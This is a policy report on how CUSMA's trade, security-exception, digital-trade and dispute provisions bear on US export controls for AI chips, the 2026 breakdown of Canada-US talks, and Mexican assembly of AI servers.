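Chapter 2 of CUSMA, *National Treatment and Market Access for Goods* (International Trade Administration, 2023), covers trade in goods. Article 2.10 requires the three countries to let in many kinds of computers and chips duty-free.

Article 2.14 mostly requires openness about export licensing. Each government must publish its licensing procedures, the goods they cover, the criteria for applying and any exemptions. It has up to 30 days after a new procedure takes effect to publish it, so BIS could impose a requirement before publishing it. If Canada asked how many licences BIS had granted for a product, the United States would have to give the total "to the extent practicable", without revealing confidential business information. Under paragraph 4, the article does not require any government to grant a licence. The paragraph also protects members' commitments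 under the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups, without requiring members to adopt the same controls.

Article 2.15 bans charges on exports to another member unless the same charge applies to goods sold at home. The United States therefore could not take a share of chip sales to Canada, as it does with H200s sold to China, unless it charged American buyers too. Collecting that share through an import tariff would raise a separate problem under Article 2.10. The security exception could override both articles.

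### If BIS required a licence for Canada

Suppose BIS adds Canada to the five countries whose locally owned companies need a licence for advanced AI chips. A Canadian company that has ordered 3,000 H100s for a data centre in Quebec would then have to wait for a licence, which BIS could refuse.

Canada's complaint would rest on Article 2.11, which forbids any "prohibition or restriction" on exporting a good to another member, except as Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows. The GATT is the World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods, and its Article XI covers both bans and export licences. A licence that officials can refuse would very likely count as a restriction. The United States could not rely on Article 2.14, because that article's statement that nobody has to grant a licence applies only to the article itself. GATT Article XI permits temporary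 export limits to relieve a critical shortage of essential products, but a lasting rule against diversion would be hard to defend on that ground.

Chapter 2 applies to "trade in goods of a Party" unless the treaty provides otherwise, and TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan. The United States could therefore argue that the chapter does not cover the chip, even if Nvidia ships it from a warehouse in Texas. Canada could reasonably reply that Article 2.11 protects imports of goods "of another Party" but exports of "any good destined for the territory of another Party", wherever the good was made.

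If the server goes straight from Taiwan to Quebec, Canada's position is weaker. BIS calls that shipment a reexport, and the United States could argue that Article 2.11 covers only goods leaving a member's own territory. Article 2.14 is explicitly limited in that way. Much of the trade in AI hardware could therefore fall outside CUSMA's export rules, even though BIS claims authority over it.

A narrower American measure would be easier to defend. Article 2.11.3 lets a country that restricts exports to a non-member require that its own goods, when exported to another member, not be re-exported to the restricted country. The United States could make a Canadian buyer promise not to send American goods on to China. The permission ends once someone in Canada has "consumed" the good, which the chapter defines to include using it to produce another good. A chip that a Canadian factory builds into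 a server may count as consumed. In that case, BIS would still claim authority over the server under the EAR, but the United States would need the security exception to justify that claim under CUSMA.

### The security exception

Under Article 32.2, nothing in CUSMA prevents a member from applying measures "that it considers necessary" to protect "its own essential security interests" or to fulfil its obligations on international peace and security (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*, 2023). The article also lets a government withhold information if it decides that disclosure would harm its essential security.

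GATT Article XXI also has the words "which it considers necessary", but it allows such measures only in listed circumstances:

- measures relating to nuclear materials
- measures relating to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military establishment
- measures taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations"

CUSMA has no such list. The Canadian trade lawyer Lawrence Herman (2026) calls this a "gaping loophole" and writes that the United States strong-armed Canada and Mexico into dropping the limits in 2018. The history is less one-sided than that, because Canada had signed the CPTPP, the Pacific trade pact that went ahead without the United States, eight months before CUSMA. Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020) describes CUSMA's broader wording as in keeping with that agreement.

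The missing list matters because WTO panels have relied on it. The first of them ruled in 2019, after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia argued that it alone could judge its security needs. The panel disagreed. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) quotes its conclusion that the clause on war and emergencies is "not totally 'self-judging'", so a panel could decide whether an emergency existed. Russia still won, because the panel found that its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency.

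The United States lost disputes over the same clause in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its 2018 tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. Four panels found that it had not imposed them in time of war or a comparable emergency, according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group. Later that month, another panel rejected the same defence of a rule that required importers to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese.

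In a statement on the metals cases, USTR (2022) said the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO panels cannot review national security issues. *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs* (Larson, 2023) reports that the United States appealed all five rulings in January 2023. The WTO's appeal body had had too few members to hear a case since 2019, so the appeals left the rulings in what JD Supra's *Dispute resolution at the WTO* calls an "appellate void".

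### Could a CUSMA panel review the licence?

The argument against review is that a panel has nothing to check under CUSMA. In the WTO cases, the panels asked whether a listed circumstance existed, which is a matter of fact. Article 32.2 requires only that the government consider the measure necessary. If BIS says the government considers it necessary, a panel that disagreed would be replacing the government's judgement with its own, which the words "it considers" seem to rule out.

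Canada's official view is that a member can still challenge "the grounds upon which this exception is invoked" before a panel. Other parts of the treaty support this view. Article 32.12 expressly removes Canada's decisions on foreign investment from dispute settlement, and Article 32.6 limits what a panel may decide about retaliation over cultural industries. The negotiators put no similar limit in Article 32.2, the security exception, although they had a model in the US free trade agreement with South Korea. A footnote in that agreement requires a panel to find that the security exception applies whenever a government invokes it.

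These arguments give Canada a good chance of getting a hearing, but they may not be enough to win. The treaty requires panels to follow the customary rules of interpretation, which include good faith. A panel could therefore ask whether the United States was honestly acting on a security interest and whether the licence had some plausible connection to it. The 2019 WTO panel applied much the same test to the parts of GATT Article XXI that the panel left to a government's judgement.

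A chip licence would probably pass. BIS has argued since 2022 that China could use AI chips for weapons and surveillance, and if even a few chips had reached China through Canada, a panel would have little reason to doubt the American motive. The result might differ if American officials had said publicly that the licences would end once Canada opened its dairy market. Canada could then argue that security was a pretext, which a panel could judge more easily than whether a real security measure was necessary.

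No panel has settled the question. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, lists nine chapters that CUSMA panels had been asked to interpret, and Chapter 32 is not among them.

Herman proposes rewriting the exception so that the United States would first have to notify and consult Canada and Mexico, and show with verifiable facts that the partner targeted by the measure had contributed significantly to the problem. A third party could then review the measure's scope. BIS could still require licences for Canada, but only with evidence that Canada was a significant source of diverted chips. Washington has little reason to accept this change, since the present wording already lets it act without such evidence.

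### What Canada could win

The procedure is in Chapter 31, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Canada would ask for consultations and could request a panel 75 days later. Choosing the panellists takes about 30 days if both sides keep to the schedule. The panel then has 150 days for its initial report and 30 more for the final one, after which the governments have 45 days to agree on a solution:

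75 + 30 + 150 + 30 + 45 = 330 days

The Canadian company would have waited 11 months for its H100s, and BIS would not have to release them even if Canada won on every point. If the governments could not agree, Canada could suspend trade benefits of equivalent effect, such as by putting tariffs on American goods. It should first look for goods in the same sector, but tariffs on American servers would mostly hurt Canadian data centres, so Canada would have a strong case for choosing another sector.

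The company could not bring the case itself. Article 31.21 bars each member from allowing anyone to sue another member in its courts for breaking CUSMA, and the treaty's system for investor claims against governments does not apply to Canada. The company would have to persuade the Canadian government that its order was worth a dispute with the United States.

Canada could take the complaint to the WTO instead, but under Article 31.3 it must choose one forum. WTO law is better for Canada because the United States would have to show that its licence fits one of the circumstances listed in GATT Article XXI, though the clause on goods that supply a military establishment might help the United States do so. But if Canada won, the United States could appeal and leave the ruling unenforceable, as it did in the steel cases. CUSMA has no appeal stage, so Canada could retaliate if it won there, but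 it would first have to overcome CUSMA's broader security exception.

A third argument does not depend on who judges security. Article 31.2 lets a country complain about a measure that breaks no rule but denies it a benefit it could reasonably have expected from certain chapters, including the one on goods. Canada could accept that Article 32.2 permits the licence and still ask for compensation, pointing out that American national-security controls had long made an exception for Canada. The United States would reply that no country can reasonably expect unrestricted access to military-relevant technology under a treaty that lets each member protect its own security.

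### Data, computing facilities and source code

According to the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), Chapter 19 of CUSMA limits what governments can require of companies from the other member countries. This matters to any government that wants *sovereign compute*, which usually means AI computing capacity under its own country's ownership, law or control. The chapter gives governments plenty of room to fund domestic data centres but little room to force private companies to use them.

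| What the government wants to do | Position under Chapter 19 |
|---|---|
| Subsidise data centres on condition that they are built at home | Allowed |
| Buy computing power for its own use only from domestic data centres | Outside the chapter |
| Keep its own tax records at home, even on a contractor's servers | Outside the chapter |
| Make American AI companies serve local customers from local servers | Banned by Article 19.12, unless an exception applies |
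| Stop companies sending personal data abroad | Banned by Article 19.11, unless the rule meets strict conditions |
| Demand source code before software goes on sale | Banned by Article 19.16, with an exception for specific investigations |

Article 19.12 bars a government from requiring companies to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there. The chapter defines these facilities as servers and storage devices for commercial use, which clearly includes a rack of H100s. If Canada required every AI company with Canadian customers to run its models in Canada, an American company could keep its servers in Virginia and ask the U.S. government to complain.

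Global Affairs Canada reads the article as allowing governments to limit a subsidy or tax credit to companies that put their servers in the country. Canada can therefore offer the same American company money to build in Quebec. The difference is that the company may decline the money and still sell to Canadians.

Article 19.11 bars governments from restricting the transfer of information across borders when the transfer is for a company's business. A restriction is allowed if it is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, limits transfers no more than that objective requires, and is not arbitrary or a disguised barrier to trade. A footnote disqualifies any restriction that treats transfers differently only because they cross a border, if this puts suppliers from another member at a disadvantage. A Canadian rule that kept medical records off poorly secured servers, at home or abroad,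 would have a better chance of qualifying than one that kept the records in Canada.

Article 19.12 lacks even that built-in exception. Bot Populi's *What the USMCA means for data localization* argues that this makes Article 19.12 stricter than the corresponding CPTPP rule. A government that wanted to require local servers would have to rely on the security exception or on the general exceptions in Article 32.1, which cover matters such as public order, health and compliance with privacy laws.

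That gives Canada a reason to hesitate before narrowing Article 32.2. If the Canadian government required the computers running its power grid or hospitals to be in Canada, it could call the requirement necessary for its essential security, as the United States would for a chip licence. The tests Herman proposes for American measures would presumably bind Canada as well.

The exclusions for governments are broader. Chapter 19 does not apply to government procurement or to information held or processed on a government's behalf. A Canadian ministry can therefore require its contractor to run a language model on servers in Ottawa. CUSMA's procurement chapter applies only between the United States and Mexico, but the ministry still has to consider other procurement commitments, such as those under the WTO. CUSMA's separate rules on investment and services also still apply, and some subsidies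 or local requirements might conflict with them.

Article 19.16 bars a government from requiring a company to hand over a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using the program. The rule also covers products that contain the software, so it would apply to the code built into an AI chip. If Congress required chips to report their location, Canada could not demand the code behind that feature as a general condition of selling the chips there. A Canadian regulator could still order the company to make the code available for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against leaks. Canada could also ask for the code when buying the chips itself, because the chapter does not cover government procurement.

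It is less clear whether the rule protects model weights. The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", whereas weights are numbers that a program uses when it runs. A government that wanted to test a model before release might be able to demand its weights without demanding source code, but a company could argue that the two are too closely connected to separate.

Canada would struggle to use CUSMA's digital trade chapter to challenge BIS's November 2026 rule on renting out chips, because the rule controls the chips and leaves data free to cross the border. The treaty's security exception would apply in any case, because it covers every chapter.

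### Trade talks with a non-market country

Article 32.10 is the closest CUSMA comes to coordinating its members' policies towards China. It covers any country that at least one member treated as a non-market economy under its trade-remedy laws when the three signed CUSMA on 30 November 2018, and with which no member had a free trade agreement. China fits the definition because the United States treated it as a non-market economy. The United States treated Vietnam the same way, but the article does not cover Vietnam because Canada and Mexico had already signed the CPTPP with it.

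A member that wants a free trade agreement with such a country has to follow these steps:

1. It tells the other members at least three months before talks begin.
2. If they ask, it gives them as much information as possible about its objectives.
3. It lets them review the full text at least 30 days before signing.

If it then enters into the agreement, the other two can end CUSMA on six months' notice and replace it with a bilateral agreement that keeps all of CUSMA's provisions except those they agree to drop.

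The threat in Article 32.10 adds less than it appears to. Global Affairs Canada points out that any member can already leave CUSMA on six months' notice without giving a reason. The article is harder to use in one respect, because both of the other members must act together. If Canada signed a free trade agreement with China, the United States would need Mexico's agreement to replace CUSMA under the article, though it could still withdraw alone. The article does give the other members early warning, a chance to read the text of the new agreement and a ready-made replacement for CUSMA.

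CUSMA's clause is also more even-handed than the similar one in Malaysia's agreement, which only the United States can use. It binds all three members, so an American free trade agreement with China would give Canada and Mexico the same right. Which countries count depends on how the members classified them in 2018, so the United States does not decide this alone.

Article 32.10 does not define "free trade agreement". A deal that removed tariffs on most trade with China would clearly qualify, but one that lowered them only on canola and electric cars might not. The article would not cover many dealings in AI infrastructure. For example, Canada could let a company fill a data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips, or rent computing power to Alibaba, without having to notify its partners under the article. The United States could still respond with its own export controls and tariffs, and Article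 32.2 would give it a defence under CUSMA if it called the response a security measure.

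## The 2026 CUSMA review and the breakdown of Canada–US talks

CUSMA is due to expire on 1 July 2036 unless all three members agree to extend it. The United States declined to extend it on 1 July 2026. Separate talks between Canada and the United States collapsed on 21 August. The next day, the United States put 50 per cent duties on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods.

No public record shows that the two governments discussed export controls on AI chips. American officials wanted commitments on "economic security" and digital trade, and Canada says they also wanted limits on its trade deals with other countries. Any of these could affect who builds data centres in Canada and which rules they follow.

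### How CUSMA can be extended or ended

Article 34.7 gives the treaty a 16-year term and required the members to review it together on its sixth anniversary. If all three had confirmed in writing that they wanted another 16 years, the treaty would have run until 2042. The alternative was annual reviews for up to a decade, as Global News' *What happens to CUSMA on July 1?* (2026) explained. The members can still extend the treaty at any time before it expires if all three agree.

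Declining to extend CUSMA is much milder than leaving it. Under Article 34.6, a member can withdraw on six months' written notice, and the treaty then stays in force between the other two. Under annual reviews, the treaty's rules on goods and data continue to apply to all three members even if they agree on nothing. Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator with the United States, called the July review date "kind of a checkpoint" rather than "a cliff", according to BNN Bloomberg's *LeBlanc accuses U.S. of weaponizing dependency* (2026).

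The reviews give Washington more frequent chances to ask for concessions. RBC, a Canadian bank, described the treaty as staying in force "under continuous pressure of renegotiation".

### From the review to the August duties

In its 2026 annual list of foreign trade barriers, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) objected to Canada's dairy quotas, its preference for Canadian suppliers in government contracts, and its provincial liquor boards, several of which had stopped distributing American alcohol (BNN Bloomberg, *Key U.S. complaints against Canada ahead of trade review*, 2026). Geist's *Digital Trade Alignment* (2026) points out that USTR also criticised a Canadian federal plan for a "sovereign cloud" to hold government data. This was the complaint closest to AI infrastructure, but it concerned who may store government data rather than access to chips.

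The United States cited the treaty's "shortcomings" when it refused the extension, according to *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal's 'shortcomings'* (Van Dyk, 2026). *U.S. flags concerns over Canada's ties to China* (Global News, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also said the White House was worried that Beijing could use Canada as a back door into the American market. In January Canada had agreed to admit a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on canola. Greer was concerned about Chinese goods moving south through Canada and did not mention BIS's concern about American chips moving in the opposite direction.

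On 20 July President Trump signed three proclamations imposing duties under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930. This law lets a president impose duties of up to 50 per cent on a country's goods if he finds that the country has discriminated against American commerce. No president had used it for tariffs before. The proclamations dealt with Canada's treatment of American alcohol, dairy products and motor vehicles. The one on vehicles, the White House's *Imposing Additional Duties to Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026), set the rate at 50 per cent from 19 August. Together, the duties would apply to about 5 per cent of Canada's exports to the United States, according to Semafor's *Trump delays Canada tariffs, saying trade deal is near* (2026).

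The law firm Thompson Coburn noted that the duties had no exception for products that qualify under CUSMA. They did exclude goods covered by Section 232, a separate law on national-security tariffs, including semiconductors. The duties therefore have little direct effect on Canada's supply of AI chips, which it mostly imports.

Late on 18 August, less than two hours before the duties were to begin, Trump postponed them until 22 August and said there was a deal, "subject to the finalization of documents". According to CJME, USTR announced that the deal would open Canada's market to all American goods and include "economic security commitments" and "digital trade alignment". Prime Minister Mark Carney reported substantial progress but gave no terms. The talks failed three days later, and the duties took effect on the morning of 22 August.

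Greer then described the US offer in an interview republished by The Straits Times as *US offer to Canada included tariff cuts before talks collapsed* (2026). The United States would have dropped a 10 per cent tariff on lumber, halved the 50 per cent tariff on aluminium and most Canadian steel, cut the tariff on some cars from 25 per cent to as little as 7 per cent, and suspended the new duties. The two countries would also have cooperated on critical minerals and *transshipment*, the routing of goods through a third country. Transshipment is the item closest to chip diversion, but in tariff talks it usually refers to goods that avoid a tariff by changing their apparent origin.

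Canada responded with tariffs of 50 per cent on American steel and aluminium products and 15 to 50 per cent on hundreds of other goods, to begin on 8 September. On 24 August Trump threatened to raise the tariff on all Canadian cars, trucks and parts to 50 per cent on 1 January 2027.

### Two accounts of why the talks failed

Carney said that the Americans "asked too much and offered too little". He said they wanted to restrict Canada's trade deals with other countries, weaken its protections for the French language and keep high tariffs on some vehicles. Dominic LeBlanc, the minister responsible for trade with the United States, told a parliamentary committee in November that Carney's statements were correct, but he would not discuss the details, according to BNN Bloomberg's *LeBlanc fields questions about trade negotiations with Trump administration* (2026).

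Greer replied on Canadian television on 26 August. He said the United States had made no last-minute demands and that Carney's description "goes far beyond anything we've discussed", according to AM 800 CKLW's *Trump's trade czar says U.S. didn't make last-minute trade demands* (2026). He said French-language rules were the "farthest thing" from a red line. He blamed the collapse on Canadian concerns about the deal's "implementation", according to CBC News' *Trump's top trade negotiator disputes Canadian assertion that U.S. made last-minute demands* (2026).

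Trump had weakened that defence the day before, when CNN asked whether the United States had changed its terms in the final hours and he answered, "That sounds like me." Greer said the president was speaking off the cuff. The New York Times and Bloomberg also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stepped into the talks and contacted Carney several times before they ended. Lutnick's department includes BIS, so he could easily have raised chip controls, but there is no public sign that he did.

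On trade with other countries, the two accounts may be closer than they sound. Greer said Canada would be expected to raise tariffs to keep other countries' goods from flooding its market. Carney said the Americans wanted Canada to act against other trading partners without offering enough in return. A promise to keep tariffs high against a third country restricts any trade deal with that country, because lowering tariffs is usually the main purpose of such a deal. Both men could therefore be describing the same request, Greer as protection for the North American market and Carney as a limit on Canadian trade policy. Neither government has published the draft, so outsiders can't tell whether it also gave Washington a formal say in that policy.

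### What "economic security" could have covered

On 19 August, Greer said the two sides had managed to "align on important things like economic security and digital security", Global News reported. He did not explain either term. The best reason to think chip controls could have been part of the Canadian deal is that the economic security commitments in the agreement Malaysia signed in 2025 include aligning with American export controls.

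There are also reasons to doubt it. Greer described the American offer in some detail after the talks failed, when he had a strong incentive to show that it was reasonable, and did not mention export controls. Carney did not mention them either when he listed the demands he found unacceptable. The United States also had less to ask for, since Canada already controls many of the same goods. But both men may have left out terms they had agreed on, so their silence is better evidence that export controls did not cause the collapse than that the draft omitted them.

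If Canada had accepted wording like Malaysia's, the largest practical change might have been to Canadian law. Canada's general control on re-exporting American goods may not cover an H100 made in Taiwan. A promise to align with American controls could have required the government to control exports of such chips itself. A Toronto dealer who sent one to a forbidden buyer would then have faced prosecution in Canada as well as American penalties. The promise might also have required Canadian data centres to check who ultimately owns their customers.

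The American demands may also have concerned investment. In *Canada-US Trade Talks hit a road bump*, the trade law scholar Paulsen (2026) cited a warning from Canada's former chief negotiator, Steve Verheul, that the demands would seriously affect how Canada attracts investment. She asked whether Washington wanted American companies exempted from some Canadian reviews while Canada restricted investors from elsewhere, subject to consultations with the United States, but wrote that she was still struggling to find facts about the demands. Under such an arrangement, an Emirati fund that wanted to buy a data centre in Alberta might have needed American approval in practice, although Canadian law would still leave the decision to Ottawa.

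### What "digital trade alignment" could have covered

Canada had already given up two digital measures that the United States disliked. It cancelled a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, days after Trump threatened to end trade talks over it, and in 2026 it dropped a levy on streaming services. The Canadian Shield Institute's *We Need a Digital Strategy for the Trade War* (2026) criticized Canada for always seeming to concede on digital policy to save car manufacturing or dairy.

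Geist expected any new agreement to turn these reversals into formal commitments that a later government would find hard to undo. He also expected firmer promises to let data cross the border and tighter limits on *data localisation* rules, which require companies to keep data in the country. Such promises could constrain the federal sovereign cloud and could also affect Alberta's Sovereign Compute Environment, which excludes companies subject to the CLOUD Act. That American law lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when they store it abroad.

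CUSMA's digital chapter excludes government procurement, so a ministry can require Canadian servers for its own data. The United States has complained about such plans, so this exclusion is probably where "alignment" would matter most for AI infrastructure. Without the exclusion, an American cloud company that can now only lobby against a federal contract could challenge it, if the US government took up the case.

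Appleton (2026), in *Reading the Trade War*, interpreted the phrase more pessimistically. He concluded that alignment meant Canadian rules moving towards American ones, and he rejected a narrower reading in which the phrase covered only technical matters such as electronic signatures. He linked the phrase to a July 2025 US executive order that makes it American policy to have other countries adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models. The order also directs officials to look for foreign regulations that make American products less competitive.

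The order is good evidence of what the administration wants in general, but weaker evidence of what these negotiators had agreed, because it is a policy on AI exports and does not mention the Canadian deal. Appleton's point about timing holds either way. In June 2026 Canada announced a plan for sovereign computing without passing a law to support it. If it had signed a digital agreement in August, any later law would have had to comply with that agreement. A president can remove a tariff by proclamation, but Canada would need American consent to change a treaty rule, unless it left the whole treaty.

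Geist also wrote that the US government had begun deciding who could use the most capable AI models and when. He suggested that, in return for alignment, Canada could seek a promise that its companies and agencies would face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusions based on nationality. Neither government has said that Canada asked for this. A similar promise on chips would matter at least as much to Canadian data centres, since BIS can change its country groups without consulting Ottawa.

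### Canada's other deals and the EU agreement

After reports that the United States had demanded control over future Canadian trade negotiations, Paulsen compared CUSMA's clause on deals with non-market economies to a broader clause in Malaysia's agreement that can apply to a deal with any country. Simon Evenett, a trade economist she quotes, calls clauses like Malaysia's "poison pills" because they weaken a country's position in negotiations with other countries.

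On 30 October, ten weeks after the talks with Washington failed, Canada and the European Union finished negotiating a digital trade agreement. It is Canada's first stand-alone agreement on the subject, according to Geist's *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement* (2026). Officials are still checking the legal text and probably won't publish it for months.

Geist expects it to resemble the EU's agreement with Singapore, which took effect in February 2026. That agreement protects data flows between them, bans data localisation and prevents governments from forcing companies to disclose source code. It excludes information that a government holds or has others process on its behalf, and the EU refused to negotiate its rules on personal data.

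If Geist is right, the EU agreement will differ less from CUSMA than its timing suggests. Like CUSMA, it would generally prevent Canada from requiring private companies to use local servers but let it keep government data at home. The main benefit for Canada may be in bargaining. When American negotiators next ask for a narrower exclusion for government data, Canada can point out that the EU, a much larger market, accepts the broad one. *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports a related argument that Verheul made in October. He expected the United States to keep pressing its digital complaints but thought Canada could gain strength by working with allies that have similar interests.

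The EU agreement can't give Canada a substitute for American chips, because no European company makes chips comparable to Nvidia's. It could, however, test any clause that gives the United States a say over Canada's future deals. If that clause were worded like Malaysia's, the United States could object that European digital rules harm American technology companies and threaten to end its agreement with Canada.

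### Where the talks stood in early December

Canadian officials decided not to wait for Trump to leave office. On 19 November, LeBlanc, Charette and other senior officials told a government advisory committee that Canada should seek a deal soon because some businesses were running out of time. They would not accept just any deal, according to four sources cited in *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026). The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections had helped Canada's position but had not limited Trump's power to impose tariffs.

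Greer said on 25 November that the talks were stuck on steel, aluminium, cars and "et cetera", and that a deal would have to include something that "accommodates Canada as well" (Caruso-Moro, 2026, *U.S. trade deal must ‘accommodate’ Canada, says Trump’s representative*). He did not name digital trade or security among the obstacles. They may have been part of the "et cetera", or the two sides may have settled them in August.

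On 2 December Charette said that the G20 summit in Florida later that month was a logical opportunity for Trump and Carney to reach a deal. She wanted "the lowest rate of tariffs on the narrowest basket of goods" and conceded that a full return to CUSMA might not be possible, according to CP24's *Charette says interim deal with U.S. deal possible after midterm defeats* (2026). She also said Canada shared American concerns about China and wanted to discuss "what more can we be doing", without giving details. That could mean export controls, but it could also mean further tariffs on Chinese steel, which Canada had already restricted in 2025.

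The United States is also negotiating separately with Mexico. In spring 2026 Greer repeatedly said those talks were moving faster than the Canadian ones, but by August they had "dragged on", according to Semafor.

### Four possible outcomes

None of the likely outcomes would by itself change whether a Canadian-owned company needs a licence to buy H100s, because BIS sets licence requirements using its own country groups. The outcomes differ more in their effects on data rules and investment.

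| Outcome | Chip supply | Data rules | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension with new security terms | No licence change, but Canada might have to enforce more American controls | Probably tighter limits on local-server requirements | More certainty, perhaps with closer screening of non-American investors |
| Continued annual reviews | No change | No change | Same rules, with no guarantee after mid-2036 |
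| Separate bilateral deals | No change unless the deal covers chips | Depends on the text | Canada and Mexico could get different terms |
| US withdrawal | No licence change, but Canada loses its CUSMA complaint | Canada could require American companies to use local servers | CUSMA's protections end between the two countries |

**An extension with new security terms** would give investors the longest horizon. If a company opens a data centre in Quebec in mid-2029 and finances it over 15 years, CUSMA's present term would cover the first seven of those years, while an extension to 2042 would have covered 13. The company will probably replace its chips several times in that period, but the building and its power supply should last much longer. An extension would also give Canada its best chance to ask for a promise on chips, such as consultation before BIS requires licences for Canadian buyers.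 Malaysia accepted the obligations without getting such a promise, so Canada would have to bargain harder or offer something Malaysia could not.

**Continued annual reviews** would leave all existing rules in place, including Canada's freedom to choose domestic servers for government data. The next review is due in July 2027. By then, BIS will have several months' experience with its rule on renting out chips, and American officials could use the review to complain about Canadian data centres with Chinese customers. Canada could refuse to act without affecting the treaty's term, but it would risk new tariffs or licence requirements.

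**A separate bilateral deal** looks closest to what Charette described in December, and it could exist alongside annual reviews. It might reduce tariffs quickly, but it could be easier for a president to disregard. CUSMA has an implementing law passed by Congress and panels to settle disputes, while a deal on the Malaysian model would have neither. A bilateral deal could also leave Canada and Mexico with different rules. If only Canada agreed to align its export controls, for example, a company that makes servers in Mexico and installs them in Ontario would have to follow two sets of commitments.

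A US withdrawal from CUSMA would affect the price of AI hardware less than it would affect most other trade. Canada and the United States both belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that removes ordinary tariffs on computers and chips, so an H100 would still enter Canada free of ordinary duty. If BIS later required licences for Canadian buyers, Canada could no longer bring a complaint under CUSMA. It could still bring one at the WTO, where the security exception is narrower but the United States can block a ruling by appealing it.

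Withdrawal from CUSMA would free Canada to make American AI companies serve Canadian customers from servers in Canada. Canada's agreements with Pacific countries, and probably the one with the EU, would still limit what it could demand of companies from those places. A rule that applied only to American companies would invite retaliation, and BIS could respond by requiring licences for the chips those servers need.

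## AI servers assembled in Mexico

In the first half of 2026, Mexico supplied about a third of the servers that the United States imported, nearly as much as Taiwan. Companies, most of them Taiwanese, build them near the US border from parts made largely in Asia. Under CUSMA, the servers can enter the United States duty-free even with very little Mexican content. Losing that status might cost nothing at first, because the ordinary US tariff on servers is zero. The bigger risk is a separate US tariff on semiconductors. It applies to CUSMA goods too, and the Trump administration has considered extending it to servers.

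### What the United States buys from Mexico

Mexico supplied 34.5 per cent of US server imports and Taiwan 36 per cent, according to a study by the bank Banamex summarised in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Mexico led in the second quarter, with nearly 40 per cent. The two have replaced China, whose share of American purchases of computer equipment fell from 60.4 per cent in 2017 to 2 per cent in early 2026.

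Banamex put Mexico's server exports to American data centres at more than $60.4 billion for the six months. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures because sources count different products. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) puts all US imports of computer processing units in the same period at $143.2 billion, which would raise Mexico's share to 42 per cent.

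Servers have overtaken vehicles as Mexico's largest export to the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity*. The growth comes from higher prices, because an AI server full of Nvidia chips costs far more than the ordinary server it replaces. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from the technology industry lobby CCIA, cites census data showing that the number of processing units from Mexico fell 9 per cent between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times.

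The Atlantic Council names Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, among the main manufacturers, along with Canada's Celestica and China's Lenovo. The centre of the industry is Ciudad Juárez, across the river from El Paso, Texas. Pegatron, another Taiwanese company, reportedly has five assembly plants there, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026), a commentary on a trade law blog. The commentary adds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia strongly encouraged their Taiwanese suppliers to set up in Mexico. A finished rack can weigh more than two tonnes, so manufacturers benefit from building it within trucking distance of the customer.

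Most of a server's value still comes from Asia. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146.4 per cent in the year to June 2026, led by $28.4 billion of computer servers, according to S&P Global (2026). Some machines therefore probably reach Mexico already classed as servers and leave after further assembly and testing. The trade law commentary puts realistic Mexican content at 3 to 7 per cent of a server's value, compared with 39 per cent for a car. The United States depends on Mexico for assembly lines, which companies could rebuild elsewhere much faster than replace TSMC's chip factories.

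### From Taiwan to Texas

Suppose TSMC makes eight Nvidia B200 chips in Taiwan. A Taiwanese company mounts them on boards, and its factory in Ciudad Juárez builds the boards into a server for a data centre in Texas.

| Border | Tariff | CUSMA rule of origin | Export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Mexico | None on the chips and computers listed in CUSMA | Does not apply, because Taiwan is not a member | None from BIS for a Taiwanese-owned factory; Taiwan's own rules also apply |
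| Mexico to the United States | None | No regional value requirement for most servers | None from BIS; Mexico's own rules also apply |

On the first leg, Article 2.10 of CUSMA requires Mexico to admit the listed chips and computers duty-free from any country. Other parts, such as cabinets and cooling equipment, may not be on the list. The shipment may land in Los Angeles or Long Beach and can reach Mexico from there in under two days. It is then subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, but its destination is still Mexico, and BIS does not require a licence for ordinary buyers there.

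The headquarters test could give a different result for Lenovo, which is incorporated in Hong Kong and has main offices in Beijing and North Carolina. If BIS counts the group as headquartered in China, a supplier needs a licence to send B200s to Lenovo's Mexican factory.

The second leg needs no BIS licence because goods entering the United States are imports. If the Juárez factory sent the same server to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia instead, that would be a reexport, and BIS would require a licence.

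At the US border, the server falls under tariff code 8471.50, for which the ordinary duty is zero, according to the tariff look-up service Wove. CUSMA therefore makes no difference to the basic rate. It has protected Mexican goods from the extra duties that Washington has imposed since 2025:

- Until February 2026, Mexican goods that did not qualify under CUSMA paid 25 per cent, under the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court then struck down.
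- From 24 February to 24 July, a temporary global duty of 10 per cent replaced those tariffs.
- Since 24 July, non-qualifying Mexican goods have paid 10 per cent under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, after an investigation into goods made with forced labour.

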